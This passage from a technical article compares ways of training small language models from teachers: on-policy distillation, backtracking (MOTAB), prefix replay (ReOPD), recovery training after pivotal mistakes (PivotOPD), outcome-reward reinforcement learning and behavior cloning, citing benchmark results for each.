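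Let x be the prompt, y a response, and y₍<t₎ the part of the response before token t. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, give the two losses side by side, here with π_S for the student and π_T for the teacher:

teacher-forced loss = average over recorded y of Σₜ KL(π_T(· | x, y₍<t₎), π_S(· | x, y₍<t₎))

on-policy loss = average over the student's own y of Σₜ KL(π_S(· | x, y₍<t₎), π_T(· | x, y₍<t₎))

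The two losses differ mainly in where y comes from. The first takes every prefix from a fixed set of texts, while in the second the teacher supervises every prefix of what the student has just generated, including prefixes that already contain a mistake. The second loss also reverses the order of the distributions in the KL divergence, partly because that form is easy to estimate from the student's samples.

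For a sampled token, the estimate is ln π_S − ln π_T. If the student samples "Saturday" with probability 0.6 and the teacher assigns it 0.05, the estimate is ln 12, or about 2.5, and training makes "Saturday" less likely. If the student samples "Sunday" with probability 0.3 and the teacher assigns it 0.9, the estimate is about −1.1, and training makes "Sunday" more likely. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* notes that the usual implementation treats the prefix as fixed. Training therefore doesn't penalize a token for the bad text it leads to later.

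On-policy distillation can improve a model much more than behavior cloning does. Liao and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to solve competition mathematics with the help of Python code. The student averaged 45.0% on six tests before this training, and the teacher, which was the same model after reinforcement learning, averaged 55.5%. Cloning the teacher's recorded solutions raised the student's average to 46.1%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 55.1%.

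Chen and colleagues applied the method to models whose weights they had compressed to fewer than three bits each. After teacher-forced training, six compressed Qwen3 models kept on average 86% of their original scores on short questions, where they only had to rank given answers. They kept 56% on school arithmetic, which takes about 130 tokens per answer, but only 27% on MATH-500 (about 410 tokens) and 16% on AMC23 (about 3,200). Longer tasks are also harder, so length may not explain the whole decline, but many of the failures were clearly failures to finish. The smallest model got caught in repetitive loops:

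| Qwen3-0.6B on 200 MATH-500 problems | Original | Compressed, teacher-forced | After on-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended in a loop | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Ran out of tokens | 27% | 95% | 53% |

The student's accuracy on the full test rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the original's 27.2%. The on-policy stage also rewarded correct final answers, and this student's teacher was a larger model. The same number of additional steps of teacher-forced training helped much less, but that training also lacked the reward, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the change of prefixes.

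The success of on-policy distillation also depends on the choice of teacher. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the student hasn't already seen in training.

### When the teacher can't help

A language model teacher may give poor guidance after a prefix it would never have written, a weakness it shares with the human expert in DAgger. The larger model that took over the smaller one's mathematics solutions did little better than the smaller one when the latter had already written enough, and a teacher that can't finish a solution may not be a good guide to its next token.

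Liao and colleagues express the resulting trade-off as a bound. The gap between the loss a developer would ideally minimize and the one actually used is at most

Σₜ [2B × TV(student's histories, training histories) + teacher's average error on the training histories].

B is the largest possible loss at one step. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Training on the student's own histories makes the TV term zero but may make the teacher's error large. Training on the teacher's histories does the opposite.

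How much a student learns depends heavily on which part of its response the teacher supervises. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation*, a student with 0.6 billion parameters learned at least as much from supervision on the first 30% of its tokens as from supervision on all of them. It learned almost nothing from supervision on only the last 30%.

This could mean that the teacher's guidance gets worse along the response. It could also mean that the first tokens matter more because they determine the approach, and good guidance comes too late once the student has started on a bad one. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Liao and colleagues tested one teacher with prefixes written by different models. The student learned most when the teacher had written the prefixes, and less when a stronger model had. That favors the first explanation, although a stronger model's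 prefixes may also be less like the student's own.

A simple response is to give later tokens less weight. The weight in *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* is

1 + 0.5 × (1 − share of the response's total disagreement that came before this token),

where disagreement is the absolute difference between the two models' log-probabilities. The weight falls from 1.5 to 1, and it falls early if the student strays early. At the end of training, this raised average scores in mathematics and programming by 0.9 to 1.9 points. The gains were often larger early on. A 4-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 55.5% after ten steps, while ordinary on-policy distillation reached 52.0% at that point and 55.3% at the end.

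### Backtracking

*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOTAB, a method in which the student model writes until it goes wrong and the teacher model then continues from an earlier point. MOTAB scores each reasoning step by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the teacher assigns to its tokens. If the score drops below a threshold, MOTAB goes back to just before the step where the score fell most sharply. The threshold is lower where the teacher's predictions are uncertain, since several continuations may then be acceptable.

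The teacher writes a solution from that point, but the training text keeps the student's mistake. This text consists of the question, the student's steps up to and including the bad one, a word such as "However", and the teacher's continuation. The student then learns from this text by ordinary supervised training. The mistakes are the student's own, whereas Wu and colleagues used artificial mistakes and failed to teach self-correction.

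With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student trained with MOTAB solved 34.2% of AIME 2024 competition problems on a single try. The student solved 21.3% after cloning the teacher's solutions, and at most 27.5% with a rival method in which the teacher replaces unlikely steps as soon as they appear. MOTAB without rewinding reached 30.8%. This is weak evidence that rewinding helps, because the researchers sampled eight answers to each of the 30 problems, so the difference is 82 correct answers out of 240 instead of 74.

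In a separate test with a smaller student model, MOTAB scored 33.8% on AIME 2024 and 79.0% on MATH-500, almost the same as a form of on-policy distillation, which scored 32.9% and 79.2%. MOTAB's main advantage in that test was that it needed less memory and computing time.

### Prefix replay

Liao and colleagues' method, ReOPD, relies even more on the teacher's runs. The student never acts in the environment during training. It receives the first few turns of a recorded teacher run, including the results of any searches or code, and writes only the next action. The teacher then scores the tokens in that action. Each turn is 0.6 times as likely to be chosen for training as the one before, so in a long run the first three turns get 78% of the training.

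| Qwen3-4B student, average of six mathematics tests | Teacher | On-policy distillation | Prefix replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with 4 billion parameters | 55.5% | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| Teacher with 8 billion | 49.9% | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| Teacher with 30 billion | 62.7% | 51.1% | 52.5% |

In question answering with a search engine, the two methods scored within 0.1 points of each other. Prefix replay was at least four times as fast per rollout and called no outside tools during training.

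Liao and colleagues say that the advantage is largest when the teacher is far ahead of the student, but in the table the gain was smallest with the strongest teacher. The gain is still surprising, because the student never trains on histories that contain its own mistakes. Either those mistakes did little harm in these tasks, which allowed at most 16 tool calls, or the better guidance made up for them.

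### Learning to recover from a decisive mistake

*PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a single wrong action in ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks through text commands and a program can calculate the shortest way to finish from any state. A *pivotal mistake* is an action that makes this shortest way longer or makes the task impossible. Of 262 failed runs by three Qwen3 models, 155 contained a pivotal mistake. The first one came at a median of turn 8 to 12 out of 30.

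They then replayed 72 of these failures, all from Qwen3-8B, with different corrections:

| Change to the run | Successful replays |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| The model chooses again at the pivotal turn | 7% |
| Correct action at a random later turn | 17% |
| Correct action at the pivotal turn | 59% |
| Mistake kept, correct actions in the next two turns | 58% |

The last two rows are nearly equal, so most of these mistakes were easy to recover from. In Ross and colleagues' terms, u is small for such mistakes. But the model almost never recovered on its own.

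On-policy distillation didn't teach Qwen3-8B to take the correct action at the turns where it had made pivotal mistakes. The model failed 56% of tasks after training, down from 79%, but the share that it failed after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The median probability of the original wrong action dropped from 0.999 to less than one in 100,000. The correct action became far more likely but stayed below 1% at every one of these turns, and a student that learns only from actions it tries can't learn much about one it almost never tries.

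PivotOPD deals with this by training the student on actions it wouldn't have chosen. After each run, a teacher model reads the transcript, picks out the turns where the student probably went wrong, and names a better action for each, along with good actions for the next turn or two. A copy of the student then receives the named action as a hint and writes out reasoning that leads to it, and the student trains to write the same response without the hint. The method combines this training with reinforcement learning on the outcome.

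He and colleagues compared it with 13 other methods:

| Success rate | Outcome rewards only | Best of the 13 | PivotOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.7-billion-parameter student | 42.7% | 68.2% | 73.7% |
| WebShop (online shopping), same student | 57.0% | 68.0% | 76.6% |
| Questions with a search engine, same student | 37.7% | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| ALFWorld, 8-billion-parameter student | 35.3% | 90.8% | 93.0% |

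On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, PivotOPD raised another model's success rate by 3.2 points, against 0.2 for ordinary on-policy distillation.

The contribution of the recovery training itself is less clear. On ALFWorld, a version trained only to avoid the mistakes scored 72.5%, 1.2 points below the full method. But in replays that began right after a mistake, the full method's recovery rate was 26.9 percentage points higher than this version's, and on WebShop's validation tasks the recovery training added 21.5 points. The value of recovery training probably depends on how often the trained student still makes mistakes.

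Backtracking requires only text and a teacher that can score it, so it fits reasoning problems. Prefix replay fits tasks where every search or test run takes substantial resources and the teacher's runs already exist. PivotOPD needs an environment that can return to the moment after a mistake and continue from there, so it works in a simulated household but not on a live booking system.

### Rewarding the final outcome

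Reinforcement learning on outcomes replaces the teacher with a check of the result, such as whether the code passes its tests or the customer has the right ticket. GRPO, a common version, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the successes score 0.75 and the failures −0.25, before any rescaling. Training then makes every token of the successful attempts more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely.

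Training with a reward instead of a teacher changes the problem in two ways. The model trains on its own histories, so training matches use. It also no longer has to agree with an expert, and a run that goes wrong and recovers earns the same reward as a flawless one. Without a teacher, poor guidance on strange prefixes isn't an issue. The Qwen3 models that showed no self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment had been trained this way, though that may not be why they showed none.

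The reward doesn't show which step was wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model learns that "21" is the wrong answer but not whether it got the order of operations or the arithmetic wrong. Rewarding a successful run also reinforces any mistakes made along the way.

If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing. With a success rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups of eight attempts. A recovery that the model never tries is therefore never rewarded, a problem that on-policy distillation also had in ALFWorld. With outcome rewards alone, the 8-billion-parameter student's success rate there rose from 21% to 35%, but on tasks that involved cleaning an object it fell from 23% to 12%.

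Reinforcement learning also needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds. Chen and colleagues' Qwen3 models solved no problems right after compression, so there was nothing to reward until teacher-forced training had restored some ability. Rollouts can still be unsafe, and many conversations have no outcome that a program can check.

### When plain behavior cloning is enough

If the learner can represent the expert's policy and has plenty of varied recordings, cloning with the logarithmic loss can match interactive methods even in long tasks. Interaction also adds little in tasks where little drift can build up, such as the handwriting test.

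Training on the teacher's texts can also reduce drift if the targets are well chosen. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) trained students only on prefixes written by the teacher, but used both the single token the teacher chose and its full list of probabilities as targets. Students trained on both fitted the teacher's texts slightly worse than students trained on the probabilities alone, but stayed closer to the teacher when continuing their own text.

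Their explanation is that only some tokens have to be exact. After "Your flight is now on", only one day is right, and training on the chosen token discourages risky alternatives. At the start of a reply, "Certainly" and "Of course" are equally good, and training on the full probabilities preserves that variety. Across seven pairs of models, methods that adjusted the mix of the two to the context outperformed on-policy distillation in reasoning and programming tests, with about a tenth of the training compute. The tests mostly involved single responses, so the result may not carry over to agents whose actions change their surroundings.

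Before training, a developer can estimate how much drift there is by comparing the model's performance when it continues from its own history and from an expert's, as described earlier. For four of the five models in the medical conversations, earlier mistakes did little harm to later answers, so training on their own conversations would have had little to fix. Help with the harder follow-up questions would probably have improved their answers more.
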